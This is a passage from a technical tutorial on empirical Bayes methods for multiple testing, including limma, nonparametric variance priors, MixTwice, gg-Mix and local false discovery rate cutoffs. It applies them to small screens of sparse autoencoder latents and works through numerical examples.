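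Smyth also analysed an experiment the same size as the screens discussed here, with four microarrays comparing normal zebrafish with a mutant whose BMP2 gene is defective. The estimated ν0 was 4.17, which raised the total degrees of freedom from 3 to 7.17 and lowered the |t| needed for p = 0.001 from 12.9 to about 5.3. The moderated t ranked the two copies of BMP2 first, followed by the two copies of a known target of BMP2. The ordinary t gave the BMP2 copies scores of 24 and 20, but gave 39 to another gene whose measured change was half as large and which the moderated t ranked sixteenth.

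Efron and colleagues used a similar remedy in the radiation study, adding a constant to the denominator of t. Smyth shows that limma's moderated t is proportional to an ordinary t with a constant added to the variance. Unlike theirs, limma's constant comes from a model, so the moderated t has a known null distribution and yields p-values.

The weak point of limma is its assumption that the variances follow a distribution with a single peak. Common and rare SAE latents may well form separate groups with different noise levels, which such a distribution can't represent. Ignatiadis and Sen simulated 10,000 features, half with variance 1 and half with variance 10. With BH at 10%, limma's FDR was far below the target at two degrees of freedom, which wastes power, and above it at four.

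Silent latents have s² = 0, so their log s² is undefined and they have to be removed before the fit. Latents that fire rarely have an s² that scatters more than a chi-square variable, and limma's fit attributes the excess to real differences in noise. The estimate of ν0 is then too low, and limma borrows less information than it could. A few latents with enormous variances have the same effect. The limma manual, R-universe's *Package 'limma'*, cites a robust method for estimating ν0 and s0² that protects against hypervariable genes, the equivalent of these latents.

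### Letting the data choose the distribution

Ignatiadis and Sen drop the assumption about shape. They allow the mixing distribution h to be any distribution of positive variances and choose the one that makes the observed s² values most probable. For a given h, the density of s² is an average of chi-square densities, one for each possible σ²:

f(s²) = ∫ p(s² | σ²) dh(σ²)

The estimate of h is the distribution that maximises the sum of log f(s²) over all features, known as the nonparametric maximum likelihood estimate. It doesn't use the effects x, because the distribution of s² doesn't depend on θ. A feature with a large real effect is therefore as informative about noise as a null feature.

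A search over all possible distributions sounds hopeless, but a grid makes it manageable:

1. Take 300 candidate values of σ², evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, from the 1% quantile of the observed s² values to the largest one.
2. For every feature and every candidate, compute the chi-square density p(s² | σ²).
3. Find the 300 weights, none negative and all adding up to one, that maximise the sum of log f(s²), where f(s²) is now a weighted average of the 300 densities.

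This is a convex problem, so any locally best solution is also the best overall. Ignatiadis and Sen use a commercial solver. A slower method needs only a few lines of code. It starts with equal weights, computes each feature's posterior probabilities over the grid, replaces the weights with the average of these probabilities over all features, and repeats the last two steps.

The lowest candidate matters more than the grid's other details because no feature can have a σ² below it, which limits how small any p-value can be for a given x. Ignatiadis and Sen set it at the 1% quantile to guard against spuriously small p-values. This choice fails if more than 1% of the screened SAE latents have s² = 0, since the grid would then start at zero. That is another reason to remove silent latents first.

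The best h is a set of separate spikes, however smooth the true distribution is. In the immune-cell data, it looked nothing like limma's smooth curve. It also approaches the true h extremely slowly as the number of features grows. But Ignatiadis and Sen prove that the fine details of h don't affect the p-values, which depend on h only through the density of s² that it implies, at ν and at ν + 1 degrees of freedom. That density is easy to estimate. The average error in the p-values shrinks almost as fast as one over the square root of the number of features.

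Two very different estimates of h can therefore give nearly the same p-values, as long as both fit the histogram of s². Ignatiadis and Sen recommend that limma users plot the fitted density over that histogram. If the density fits, limma's simple shape for h is good enough for computing p-values, even if the true h has a different shape.

### The conditional p-value

If the researcher knew σ, the p-value of a feature would be the chance that a normal variable with standard deviation σ lands at least as far from zero as x:

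p(x, σ) = 2[1 − Φ(|x|/σ)]

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The researcher doesn't know σ, but h and s² together give a posterior distribution for it. The weight on each candidate σ² is proportional to

h(σ²) × (σ²)^(−ν/2) × exp(−νs²/2σ²)

The conditional p-value is the average of the known-variance p-values under these weights. If h has limma's inverse chi-square shape, this average equals limma's p-value, so the moderated t-test is a special case.

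In the screen where h puts equal weight on σ² = 0.25 and σ² = 1, feature A has s² = 0.01 and ν = 3. Its weight is proportional to 8 × exp(−0.06) = 7.53 for σ² = 0.25 and to exp(−0.015) = 0.985 for σ² = 1. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12. With x = 1.5, the known-variance p-values are 0.0027 for σ = 0.5 and 0.134 for σ = 1, and their weighted average is 0.018.

| Feature | Weight on σ² = 0.25 | Weight on σ² = 1 | p if σ² = 0.25 | p if σ² = 1 | Conditional p |
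|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.0027 | 0.134 | 0.018 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.000000002 | 0.0027 | 0.0025 |
| C | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.000000002 | 0.0027 | 0.00075 |

The features now rank C, B, A, whereas the t-test ranked them A, C, B. Nearly all of A's p-value comes from the 12% chance that its noise is high (σ² = 1). A smaller s² would hardly lower that p-value. Even with s² = 0, the probability that σ² = 0.25 would be only 8/9, and the p-value would still be 0.017. For B and C, the low-noise case adds almost nothing, so their p-values are close to 0.0027 times the probability that σ² = 1.

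In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, C would now pass BH at 10% if about 120 other features had p-values at least as small, down from about 1,500 under the t-test. A would now need about 2,900 such features, up from about 105 under the t-test.

A's demotion depends on h, which in this example rules out a standard error of 0.1. If 10% of all features had σ = 0.1 and the rest were split evenly as before, A's p-value would fall to 0.0026, about the same as B's. If 30% did, it would be about the same as C's. We can distinguish these cases from the s² values across the dictionary, though not from A's four differences alone. If no features had σ = 0.1, about 100 of the 16,384 latents would have an s² of 0.01 or less. If 10% had σ = 0.1, about 1,080 would.

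The idea is older than limma. As Ignatiadis and Sen recount, David Cox worked out the inverse chi-square case in 1975 and called the approach "partially Bayes" because it puts a prior on the variance but not on the effect. Cox also mentioned estimating the prior from a large amount of data. In *Partially Bayes p-values for large scale inference*, Ignatiadis and Ma (2025) trace the idea to a 1965 thesis that Morton Brown wrote under John Tukey. They also develop a version that averages over many plausible distributions h instead of using only the best-fitting one.

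When prompts are unpaired and the two sets have different variances, Ling and colleagues estimate how the pair of variances is distributed across features. In the simulation described earlier, where the standard tests failed, this method met the FDR target and still found many of the real effects.

### How the t-test goes wrong when s² is small

Null features with a very small s² almost always pass the t-test. Ignatiadis and Sen prove this for any h in which very small true variances are rare enough.

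The t-distribution describes x/s when both x and s vary. Lu and Stephens (2019), in *Empirical Bayes estimation of normal means*, point out that it no longer applies once s is fixed at its observed value. For a null feature, x/s then follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ/s. If s is a tenth of σ, this standard deviation is 10, so ratios of 10 are common.

In the two-variance screen, the t-test gives a null feature with s = 0.1, the value for A, p ≤ 0.05 whenever |x| is at least 0.318. That threshold is less than two-thirds of σ even for the quieter half of the features, so about 55% of null features with this s pass. At p ≤ 0.001 about 3% pass, thirty times the nominal rate. Features with a large s² offset this by almost never passing, whether or not they are null. Conditional p-values avoid this problem if h is right, because exactly 5% of null features then get p ≤ 0.05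 at every value of s².

The same problem can affect methods that also model the effects. Lu and Stephens tested one that treats x/s as t-distributed for each observed s. With two or four samples per group, the method badly underestimated the null proportion and failed to control the FDR. Replacing s² and ν with limma's moderated values fixed most of the problem.

### Guarantees when the noise levels are fixed

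The theory so far treats each σ² as a random draw from h, which is convenient but not literally true for an SAE. If the researcher repeated the screen with new prompts from the same population, each latent would keep its σ², and only x and s² would change. With σ² fixed, the conditional p-value of a particular null feature is not exactly valid. Its p-values will be too small on average if its σ² is higher than those of most other features with the same s², and too large if its σ² is lower.

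Ignatiadis and Sen show that these errors roughly cancel across features. If the researcher knew the true list of variances and used it as h, then for any cutoff c the expected number of null features with p ≤ c would be at most c times the number of features screened. For 16,384 latents and a cutoff of 0.001, this bound is about 16 false leads, the same as for ordinary p-values. *Asymptotic and compound e-values* (Ignatiadis, Wang and Ramdas, 2024) formally defines p-values with this property and calls them compound p-values.

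The false positive rate for a single null feature can still exceed the nominal rate. Ignatiadis and Sen give an example with two features and ν = 3, in which the null feature has σ² = 1 and the one with a real effect has σ² = 0.5. The null feature gets p ≤ 0.01 with probability 0.0199, almost twice the nominal rate, because the other feature's smaller variance lowers h.

In general, null p-values can be too small by a factor of up to 1/π0. BH offsets this because it controls the FDR at q × π0 rather than q. So as the number of features grows, BH with the estimated p-values keeps the FDR at or below q, even when every variance is fixed. Some procedures, such as Storey's, estimate π0 and loosen the BH cutoff accordingly, which removes this protection. Ignatiadis and Sen therefore advise using plain BH with limma or their own p-values. When they gave the real effects to the features with the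 lowest variances, the worst arrangement for the method, Storey's procedure exceeded the FDR target and BH did not.

On raw SAE activations, the opposite seems more likely. A latent that fires strongly in one condition will often have both a real effect and more noise than a null latent that rarely fires. Null features would then be less noisy than h implies, which makes their p-values conservative.

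If the differences are normal and the features independent, t-tests followed by BH control the FDR for any number of features, whatever their variances. The conditional p-values have a guarantee only in the limit, and its error bound contains a constant that nobody has worked out for practical use. With fixed variances, the bound shrinks to zero only if the number of flagged features grows faster than the ¾ power of the number screened. For 16,384 features that power is about 1,450, which gives a sense of scale but is not a threshold. With variances drawn at random and independently of which features are null, the corresponding figure is the square root, or 128. Neither theorem offers much assurance when only a dozen latents track the property being screened for. Ignatiadis and Sen don't know whether the stricter requirement for fixed variances is necessary or an artefact of their proof.

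With four pairs, the t-test's stronger guarantee is often of little use, because the test may avoid false positives only by flagging almost nothing. When Ignatiadis and Sen simulated equal variances and two degrees of freedom, the t-test found almost none of the real effects, while limma and the nonparametric method each found about half. The advantage of these two methods shrinks as ν grows. In Ignatiadis and Sen's worst-case arrangement, with variances drawn from an inverse chi-square distribution, the t-test found fewer real effects than the other two methods at two and four degrees of freedom, but more from eight upwards.

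The t-test's guarantee also depends on normal noise. Ignatiadis and Ma simulated 12 replicates of 10,000 features with noise of various shapes. When the tails were clearly lighter than the normal curve's, the t-test produced too many false positives. Partially Bayes p-values that assumed normality did too, if the variances also differed between features. A version that learned the shape of the noise from the data kept false positives within the intended limits. It assumes that every feature's noise has the same symmetric shape and differs only in scale. This is doubtful for SAE latents that fire at very different rates, but more plausible for pre-activations.

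### When to do without a model of effects

Neither limma's p-values nor the nonparametric ones require assumptions about how many features have real effects or how large those effects are. BH can use them directly to produce a list of discoveries, but they don't give an lfdr, because the probability that a feature is null depends on π0 and on the sizes of the real effects. A's p-value of 0.018 means that a null feature with the same s² would reach |x| = 1.5 about 2% of the time, but A is probably still null if nearly all features are.

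Seo and colleagues contrast this approach with methods that treat both the effect and the variance as random. Modelling only the variances makes most sense when real effects are rare. Every feature helps estimate h, but only features with real effects help estimate how large such effects are, and the researcher doesn't know which features those are. Smyth's model does include a prior on effects, which limma uses to compute the odds that a gene has changed. The moderated t doesn't require the share of changed genes, but the odds do, and estimates of that share were so unstable that Smyth recommends setting it by hand, to 1% for example.

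Not placing a prior on the effects has other advantages. Ignatiadis and Sen know of no comparable guarantee, when the variances are fixed, for methods that threshold an estimated lfdr. Confidence intervals based on their p-values stay centred on x, whereas a prior on the effects would pull them towards zero, so a researcher can report the size of a difference without shrinkage. The fit is also simpler because it estimates a distribution over one quantity instead of two.

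A list from BH is enough when every flagged latent will go through the same quick follow-up test, such as steering the model with it. It is less useful when each follow-up takes a lot of work and the researcher has to choose which latents to test. To choose, the researcher needs the lfdr of each latent, which requires estimating how the true effects are distributed.

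## Estimating the distribution of effects and computing the local false discovery rate

The researcher observes only the estimates x, each of which is a true effect θ plus noise. The fitted h shows how much the x values would spread from noise alone. Any extra spread comes from real effects, and its size and shape show how common and how large those effects are. Several methods use this idea to compute an lfdr for each feature from the x, s² and ν of all features.

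### MixTwice

MixTwice, the method of Zheng and colleagues, represents each of the two mixing distributions by weights on a fixed grid. The effect grid has evenly spaced values a−K, …, aK, centered at a0 = 0. Zheng and colleagues use K = 15, which gives 31 candidate effects. The variance grid has candidate values b1, …, bL. The weight gk is the share of features whose true effect is ak, and hl is the share whose true variance is bl. The null proportion π0 is therefore g0.

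The model treats effects and variances as independent, so a share gk × hl of the features has effect ak and variance bl. The density of one feature's data is then

p(x, s²) = Σk Σl gk hl p(x | ak, bl) p(s² | bl)

Here p(x | ak, bl) is the normal density with mean ak and variance bl, and p(s² | bl) is the scaled chi-square density with ν degrees of freedom. The sum runs over every combination of effect and noise level, weighting each by how common it is and how probable the data are under it.

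The fitted g and h maximise the sum of log p(x, s²) over all features. The shape of h is unrestricted, but g must have a single peak at zero, so its weights cannot increase with distance from zero. They may fall faster on one side than on the other.

*False discovery rates* (Stephens, 2016) gives the main argument for this constraint. If an effect of exactly zero is plausible, then effects very close to zero should be plausible too, and larger effects should be progressively rarer. The constraint applies to all effects, including those too small to detect, so the detectable ones can still form two groups, one positive and one negative. The constraint also makes the fit more stable. Without it, the best-fitting g is a few point masses, which can understate the uncertainty about a feature's effect.

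The argument is weaker for SAE latents because a dictionary trained for sparsity could contain a few latents that respond strongly to the property and thousands that don't respond at all, with little in between.

Fitting g and h together is harder than fitting h alone. The weights gk and hl multiply each other, so the problem may not be convex, and a search can stop at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Fitting either distribution with the other held fixed is a convex problem, so Zheng and colleagues tried alternating between the two. This was slower than solving for both at once with a general-purpose optimiser (the augmented Lagrangian method), which performed well in their experiments.

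The manual for their R package (Zheng and Newton, 2022, *Large-Scale Hypothesis Testing by Variance Mixing*) lists a different default, an expectation–maximisation (EM) method. In outline, such a method applies the repeated averaging described earlier for h to every combination of effect and variance. After each round, wherever the new g rises with distance from zero, the method replaces the neighbouring weights that cause the rise with their average.

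The package still offers the older optimiser. Running both is a cheap check that the search hasn't stopped at a poor solution.

Once g and h are in place, Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability of each candidate effect:

P(θ = ak | x, s²) ∝ gk Σl hl p(x | ak, bl) p(s² | bl)

The lfdr is this probability at a0 = 0, after rescaling the probabilities to add up to one. MixTwice also returns the local false sign rate (lfsr), which is the smaller of the posterior probabilities that θ ≤ 0 and that θ ≥ 0.

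The grid spacing affects what counts as zero. A grid from −6 to 6 with 31 points has a spacing of 0.4, so a feature with a true effect of 0.1 will mostly count as null.

### The calculation for A, B and C

Suppose the fitted distribution of effects puts probability 0.025 on −3, 0.95 on 0 and 0.025 on 3. As before, half of the features have σ² = 0.25, half have σ² = 1, and ν = 3.

We start with the weights on the two variances, which we computed from h and s² in the previous section. For each combination of θ and σ, we then compute the density of x, which is proportional to exp[−(x − θ)²/(2σ²)]/σ.

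For feature A, with x = 1.5 and s² = 0.01:

- The weights are 0.8844 on σ² = 0.25 and 0.1156 on σ² = 1.
- If θ = 0, the density of x is 0.8844 × 2e^(−4.5) + 0.1156 × e^(−1.125) = 0.01965 + 0.03754 = 0.05719.
- If θ = 3, the density is also 0.05719, because 1.5 is as far from 3 as it is from 0.
- If θ = −3, the density is about 0.000005.
- Multiplying by the probabilities of the effects gives 0.95 × 0.05719 = 0.05433 for zero, 0.025 × 0.05719 = 0.00143 for 3, and almost nothing for −3.
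- The lfdr is 0.05433 / (0.05433 + 0.00143) = 0.97.

For feature C, with x = 3 and s² = 0.25:

- The weights are 0.7220 on σ² = 0.25 and 0.2780 on σ² = 1.
- If θ = 0, the density of x is 0.7220 × 2e^(−18) + 0.2780 × e^(−4.5) = 0.003088. Nearly all of it comes from the second term.
- If θ = 3, the density is 0.7220 × 2 + 0.2780 × 1 = 1.722.
- If θ = −3, the density is again negligible.
- Multiplying by the probabilities gives 0.95 × 0.003088 = 0.00293 for zero and 0.025 × 1.722 = 0.04305 for 3.
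- The lfdr is 0.00293 / (0.00293 + 0.04305) = 0.06.

The same steps give B an lfdr of 0.26. B has the same x as C, but its larger s² makes the high noise level much more likely, and a null feature reaches x = 3 more often when the noise is high.

A had the smallest t-test p-value of the three features, but the four measurements slightly raised its probability of being null, from 0.95 for an average feature to 0.97. They nearly rule out an effect of −3 but don't help distinguish 0 from 3. An lfdr can also be much larger than a p-value. C's conditional p-value was 0.00075, but C still has a 6% chance of being null because null features are so common.

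A's result depends heavily on there being no effects near 1.5. Suppose instead that half of the real effects have size 1.5, so that −3, −1.5, 1.5 and 3 each have probability 0.0125. The next table shows the lfdr under both distributions of effects, and also how it changes if 10% of all features have a true standard error of 0.1, with the other 90% split evenly as before.

| Real effects | Features with σ = 0.1 | A | B | C |
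|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±3 | none | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| ±3 | 10% | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| ±1.5 and ±3 | none | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| ±1.5 and ±3 | 10% | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.11 |

A ranks first only in the last row, where the dictionary contains both features with noise that low and effects of that size. Very low noise alone does not help A, because 1.5 is halfway between 0 and 3 at any noise level.

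MixTwice could not return the ±3 distribution if its grid also included 1.5, because having no weight at 1.5 and some at 3 breaks the single-peak rule. The fit would have to give 1.5 at least as much weight as 3, and some of that weight would probably come from zero. In simulations by Seo and colleagues, methods with the single-peak rule underestimated π0 when the real effects formed two separate groups.

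### gg-Mix

Seo and colleagues propose a method without the constraint, called gg-Mix, which also avoids the joint search. It relies on splitting the density of a feature's data into two factors:

p(x, s²) = p(s²) × p(x | s²)

The first factor depends on h but not on g, so gg-Mix fits h to the s² values alone, as in the previous section, and then holds h fixed while fitting the distribution of effects. Each step maximises a concave function, so each is a convex problem.

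The full procedure is:

1. Fit h to the s² values on the same kind of grid as before, with at least 50 candidate variances.
2. For each feature, use h and s² to compute the posterior weight wl on each candidate variance bl.
3. Describe the true effects as a spike at zero with weight π0, plus K bell curves with fixed centres and widths and unknown weights π1, …, πK.
4. For each feature, compute the density of x under the spike, Σl wl N(x; 0, bl), and under each curve. For a curve with centre γ and variance ζ² this is Σl wl N(x; γ, ζ² + bl), because the variances of the effect and the noise add.
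5. Find the weights π0, …, πK that maximise the sum of log p(x | s²) over all features plus a penalty term, (λ − 1) log π0.
6. Divide π0 times the density under the spike by the total density of x. The result is the lfdr.

Here N(x; γ, v) is the normal density at x with mean γ and variance v. Some of the curves are centred at zero and have various widths. At least 50 others have centres spread evenly over the range of x, so the distribution of real effects can have peaks away from zero.

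Fitting h first loses a little information, but it keeps a wrong assumption about the effects from distorting h. For a null feature, x² is an estimate of σ² with one degree of freedom, so with four prompt pairs a joint fit could use up to four degrees of freedom per null feature instead of three. Lu and Stephens, who also estimate the variances first, consider the loss minor when there are thousands of features.

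Stephens added a penalty that favours the largest π0 consistent with the data, because too low a π0 makes the lfdr values too small. MixTwice has no such penalty. Zheng and colleagues point out that if many real effects lie near zero, part of their contribution to the x values looks just like that of null features. Weight can then move between the two groups without changing the fit, so only an upper bound on π0 can be estimated reliably.

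gg-Mix uses Stephens's default of λ = 10. The penalty is then 9 log π0, which is what nine extra features known to be null would add to the log-likelihood. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents this is a light touch. Raising π0 from 0.90 to 0.95 improves the penalty term by only about 0.5, so it matters only where the data barely favour one value over the other. Seo and colleagues found that the results hardly changed for any λ of 3 or more. Without the penalty (λ = 1), the estimate of π0 was much too low.

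They also varied the size of the two 50-point grids, from 10 points to well over 100, with almost no effect. Two other defaults need more attention with SAE latents. The curves centred away from zero have a variance of 1, in squared units of x, which makes them far too wide to represent typical effects if those are around 0.05. Dividing every x and s by the same constant, such as the median s, solves this.

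The centres run only from the 1% to the 99% quantile of x. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, about 164 lie beyond each end. If only a dozen latents respond to the property, all of them may fall outside the range, where only the curves centred at zero can represent them. The researcher should then extend the range to the largest |x|.

### Methods with a simpler view of the noise

MixTwice and gg-Mix both build on Stephens's adaptive shrinkage method (ash). Ash uses a single-peaked distribution of effects, usually a spike at zero plus normal distributions centred at zero, and fits their weights by solving a convex problem. It has no h. The basic version treats s as the true standard error. Another version replaces the normal density of x with a t-distribution scaled by s, but Lu and Stephens showed that this is wrong once s is fixed at its observed value.

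Lu and Stephens first run limma and then give ash the moderated standard error s̃ and its ν0 + ν degrees of freedom. With these inputs, the t-distribution is correct if limma's assumption about the variances holds.

The next table holds the distribution of effects fixed, which makes it easiest to see how much this matters. It uses the distribution that includes ±1.5, with variances of 0.25 and 1. In a real screen, each method would also estimate its own distribution of effects, so the differences could be larger or smaller.

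| Treatment of the noise | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| s is the true standard error (ash, normal) | about 10^(−47) | 0.39 | 0.000001 |
| t-distribution with ν = 3 (ash, t) | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Moderated values with ν0 + ν = 8.1 (two-step) | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Two-point h (MixTwice, gg-Mix) | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.11 |

The first two rows rank A first with near certainty, only because its s happens to be small. The two-step version's values are within 0.04 of those in the last row for every feature, even though limma's single-peaked distribution poorly describes two separate noise levels.

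Zheng and colleagues saw the same contrast in real data. They compared antibodies in the blood of 12 patients with a form of rheumatoid arthritis and 12 healthy people, using 172,828 protein fragments. At an FDR of 10%, BH flagged no fragments. Ash with a t-distribution flagged 76 and tended to choose those with low standard errors, even when the estimated effects were tiny. The two-step version flagged 12 and MixTwice flagged 44, and both lists had stronger signals on average.

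Cai, Han and colleagues (2021) drop the single-peak constraint in *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Estimation and Testing for Sparse and Heteroscedastic Signals*, but still assume the standard errors are known. Their model combines a spike at zero with an effect distribution of any shape, and they fit it by EM. For a screen with four prompt pairs, gg-Mix offers the same flexibility in shape without assuming known standard errors.

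### Why z-values lose information

The two-groups model also gives an lfdr from z-values alone, without g or h. Fu, Gang and colleagues (2019) show the drawback of using only z-values in *Heterocedasticity-Adjusted Ranking and Thresholding for Large-Scale Multiple Testing*. In their example, 10% of features have a true effect of 2, the rest are null, and the known standard errors are spread evenly from 0.5 to 4.

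Two features with z = 4 can have different lfdrs. If the first has σ = 0.5, then x = 2, exactly the size of a real effect. If the second has σ = 2, then x = 8, which is four standard errors from zero and three from 2, so neither a zero effect nor a real one explains it well. The lfdr is 0.003 for the first and 0.21 for the second, but a method that uses only z has to give both the same value.

Fu and colleagues calculated the power of the best possible rule of each kind at an FDR of 10%. The rule based on p-values finds 5.0% of the real effects, the one based on z-values finds 7.2%, and the one based on x and σ finds 10.5%. The z-value rule finds more than the p-value rule because all real effects in the example are positive, and a two-sided p-value doesn't include the sign. The rule based on x and σ finds still more because it also uses the size of x expected from a real effect.

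HART estimates the density of x separately at each noise level. For a given feature, it smooths the x values of other features with similar standard errors, giving more weight to those that are probably not null. It then combines the result with the known density for null features and a separate estimate of π0. HART needs accurate standard errors, but with four pairs, two features with the same s can have very different σ, so it often pools features whose true noise levels differ.

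### When larger effects come with more noise

MixTwice and gg-Mix assume that a feature's noise level says nothing about its effect. For raw SAE activations this is doubtful. Consider again a latent that fires at strength c on a share q of the prompts with the property and never on their partners. Over n pairs, its true effect and true standard error are

θ = qc

σ = c √[q(1 − q)/n]

A latent's effect and its noise are both proportional to c. If two latents respond to the property equally reliably but one fires a hundred times as strongly, both are a hundred times as large for that latent. The share of null features can also vary with the noise, since a latent that hardly ever fires on these prompts has little noise and at most a small effect.

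The two-variance example shows how this affects the lfdr. In every row of the next table, 5% of features have effects of ±3, and the features are split evenly between the two variances. The rows differ only in how the real effects are divided between the two variance groups.

| Which features have real effects | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% at each noise level | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| 10% of those with σ² = 1, none of the others | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
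| 10% of those with σ² = 0.25, none of the others | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.04 |

A method that assumes independence gives the first row in all three cases, even if it knows g and h exactly. If the second row is the truth, the method makes C look much less likely to be null than it is. B and C are then equally likely to be null. No feature at the low noise level has a real effect, and an x of 3 is six standard errors from zero at that level, so both must be noisy features, and their s² gives no further information about whether they are null.

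Seo and colleagues tested gg-Mix on simulated data in which effects grew in proportion to σ. The FDR stayed on target when the effects followed a bell curve, but exceeded it when they formed two groups and were common. Seo and colleagues expect moderate dependence on σ to do little harm when real effects are rare, because the misspecified part of the model then has little weight. This is more reassuring about the FDR of the whole list than about single features. In the example, C's lfdr still rises from 0.06 to 0.17, even though only 5% of the features have real effects.

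*Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters* (Chen, 2022) examines this problem in estimates of how often poor children in each US neighbourhood grow up to earn high incomes. Neighbourhoods with fewer poor families have noisier estimates, and the poor children who grow up there tend to do better. Standard shrinkage pulls the noisy estimates towards the overall average, which is too low for these neighbourhoods. For a few of the outcomes studied, picking neighbourhoods by the shrunken estimates gave worse results than picking them by the raw ones.

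Chen's remedy, CLOSE, takes σ as known and lets the average and spread of the true effects change smoothly with σ, while the shape of their distribution stays the same. It suits estimation better than screening, because shifting the average with σ would generally move a spike at zero away from zero. The spike stays at zero if the average is held at zero and only the spread changes.

Lu and Stephens's two-step method provides this simpler option, since it can assume that θ/s̃^α, rather than θ, has the same distribution for every feature. With α = 0, effects are independent of the noise, and with α = 1 they grow in proportion to it. The analyst can choose α by comparing how well the two versions fit. But with α = 1 and a symmetric distribution of effects, the lfdr ranks features exactly as limma's p-values do, so it does not use the extra information in x that Fu and colleagues identified.

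For SAE latents, it may be better to remove differences in strength before the analysis by dividing each latent's activations by its average strength when active, measured on separate text. This removes c from both formulas, though θ and σ both still depend on q. Each effect then becomes a multiple of the latent's usual strength. The logarithm discussed earlier has a similar result for latents that fire strongly.

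None of these adjustments lets the null proportion vary with the noise, a problem Fu and colleagues leave open. A rough solution is to sort latents into a few groups by how often they fire on separate text and run gg-Mix on each group. Grouping by s² instead would cause the same kind of problems as filtering on it. Each group must be large enough to contain a fair number of real effects.

### Estimating the joint density directly

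Zhao and Sugasawa (2026), in *Nonparametric f-Modeling for Empirical Bayes Inference with Unequal and Unknown Variances*, allow any relationship between effect and noise. They don't estimate g or h at all. They smooth the scatter plot of x against log s² to get the joint density f(x, s²), and then derive what they need from f. Their estimate of the true effect, for example, is

x + ν s² fx / [(ν − 2) f − 2 s² fs]

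where fx and fs are the slopes of f in the direction of x and of s². If features with this s² become more common towards zero, fx points that way, and the formula moves the estimate towards zero.

To get probabilities, they use the moment generating function, which encodes a whole distribution. They prove that the moment generating function of the posterior distribution of θ/σ² and 1/σ² equals a known factor times f at a shifted point, divided by f at (x, s²). They evaluate it at a few shifts, find the least committal distribution that matches those values, and use that distribution to compute the probability that θ lies below any chosen number.

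This has two drawbacks for a small screen. The method tests whether θ lies in a range such as |θ| ≤ δ, so it doesn't give the probability that θ is exactly zero. And it needs a fairly reliable s². Zhao and Sugasawa's simulations used 10 and 20 degrees of freedom, with shifts between −0.3 and 0.3. For feature A, finding the probability that θ is below zero with a shift of 0.1 would require the value of f at

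s² = 0.01 − (2 × 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.1²)/3 = −0.09

A variance can't be negative, so the calculation fails. Smaller shifts would avoid this, but they reveal less about the shape of the posterior.

### Available software

Public code exists for most of these methods:

| Software | Noise levels | Effects | Relation between effect and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ashr (R) | s as known, or a t-distribution | single peak | independent, or effect proportional to a power of s |
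| limma with ashr (R) | inverse chi-square | single peak | independent, or effect proportional to a power of s̃ |
| MixTwice (R) | any distribution | single peak at zero | independent |
| gg-Mix | any distribution | any shape | independent |
| CLOSE (R) | known | any shape | average and spread vary with σ |
| EBNF (R), the joint-density method | any distribution | any shape | unrestricted |

Zheng and colleagues released version 2.0 of the MixTwice package in March 2022. Its main function requires only the x values, the s² values and ν. The grid-size setting for the variances defaults to 10, which is coarse for latents whose noise levels span several orders of magnitude, so a larger value would be better.

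For a screen with a handful of prompt pairs, gg-Mix is the most natural first choice in this table. It allows for the error in s², gives an lfdr for an effect of exactly zero, and doesn't require the distribution of effects to have a single peak. It took about 13 seconds on 150,000 simulated features. Running limma with ashr twice, with α = 0 and α = 1, takes little extra time. If a latent's lfdr is low in one of these fits and high in another, its lfdr depends on an assumption about the effects or the noise that can't be checked from its four measured differences.

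## Choosing the null hypothesis and the cutoff

When the real effects are ±3, feature C has an lfdr of 0.06, B of 0.26 and A of 0.97. The researcher needs a cutoff to turn these values into a shortlist, and where to set it depends on what the list is for.

### Averaging the lfdr over a list

Seo and colleagues use a rule that Sun and Cai proposed in 2007:

1. Sort the features from the lowest lfdr to the highest.
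2. For each k, average the lfdrs of the first k features.
3. Keep the longest list whose average is no greater than the target.

The average lfdr of a list is the expected share of false discoveries in it, so the rule keeps the FDR at or below the target if the fitted model is right.

In the example, the running averages are 0.06 for C alone, 0.16 for C and B, and 0.43 for all three. A 10% target keeps only C. A 20% target also keeps B, even though B has a 26% chance of being null, because C's low value brings their average below 20%.

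A list with many strong features can meet a false discovery rate (FDR) target even if it includes some much weaker ones. If 20 latents have an lfdr near zero, adding two that are each 90% likely to be null still meets a 10% target, because the average lfdr is then 1.8/22, or about 8%. In 2001, Finner and Roters called this problem "cheating with FDR".

### Capping each feature's lfdr

The alternative is to flag every feature whose own lfdr is at or below a fixed cap. A cap of 0.2 flags C but not B. The average lfdr of the flagged features can't exceed the cap, so the cap also limits the FDR.

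Soloff, Xiang and Fithian (2022), in *The edge of discovery*, derive the cap from costs. Suppose that a real discovery is worth 1 and a false one costs ω. Following up a feature then gains (1 − lfdr) − ω × lfdr on average, which is positive when

lfdr < 1/(1 + ω)

If the follow-up is a steering run that takes a few minutes, the loss from a false lead might be only a quarter of the gain from a real one. The cap is then 0.8, and B is well worth testing. For a published claim about one latent, the loss from a mistake might equal the gain from 19 correct claims. The cap is then 0.05, and even C exceeds it.

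By the same arithmetic, an FDR target should not equal the cap. With ω = 9, the cap is 0.1. Flagging ten features, one of them null, gains 9 and loses 9, so a list with a 10% FDR is no better than flagging nothing. Soloff and colleagues conclude that anyone satisfied with a 10% FDR must be willing to accept individual features with an lfdr of perhaps 0.2 or 0.3.

The averaging rule suits cases where follow-ups take few resources and some wasted runs are acceptable. It also suits claims about a whole list, such as that about 90% of its latents respond to the property. A cap is better when the evidence for each latent must be strong individually. A researcher who can run exactly ten follow-ups needs neither rule and can take the ten latents with the lowest lfdrs.

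A cap requires each lfdr estimate to be accurate, whereas errors can cancel in an average. In the earlier example where only the noisier features had real effects, the correct lfdr was 0.17 for both B and C, but a method that assumed independence gave 0.26 for B and 0.06 for C. The average of those two estimates is 0.16, close to the correct 0.17, but a cap of 0.1 would let C through by mistake.

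### A marginal cutoff for p-values

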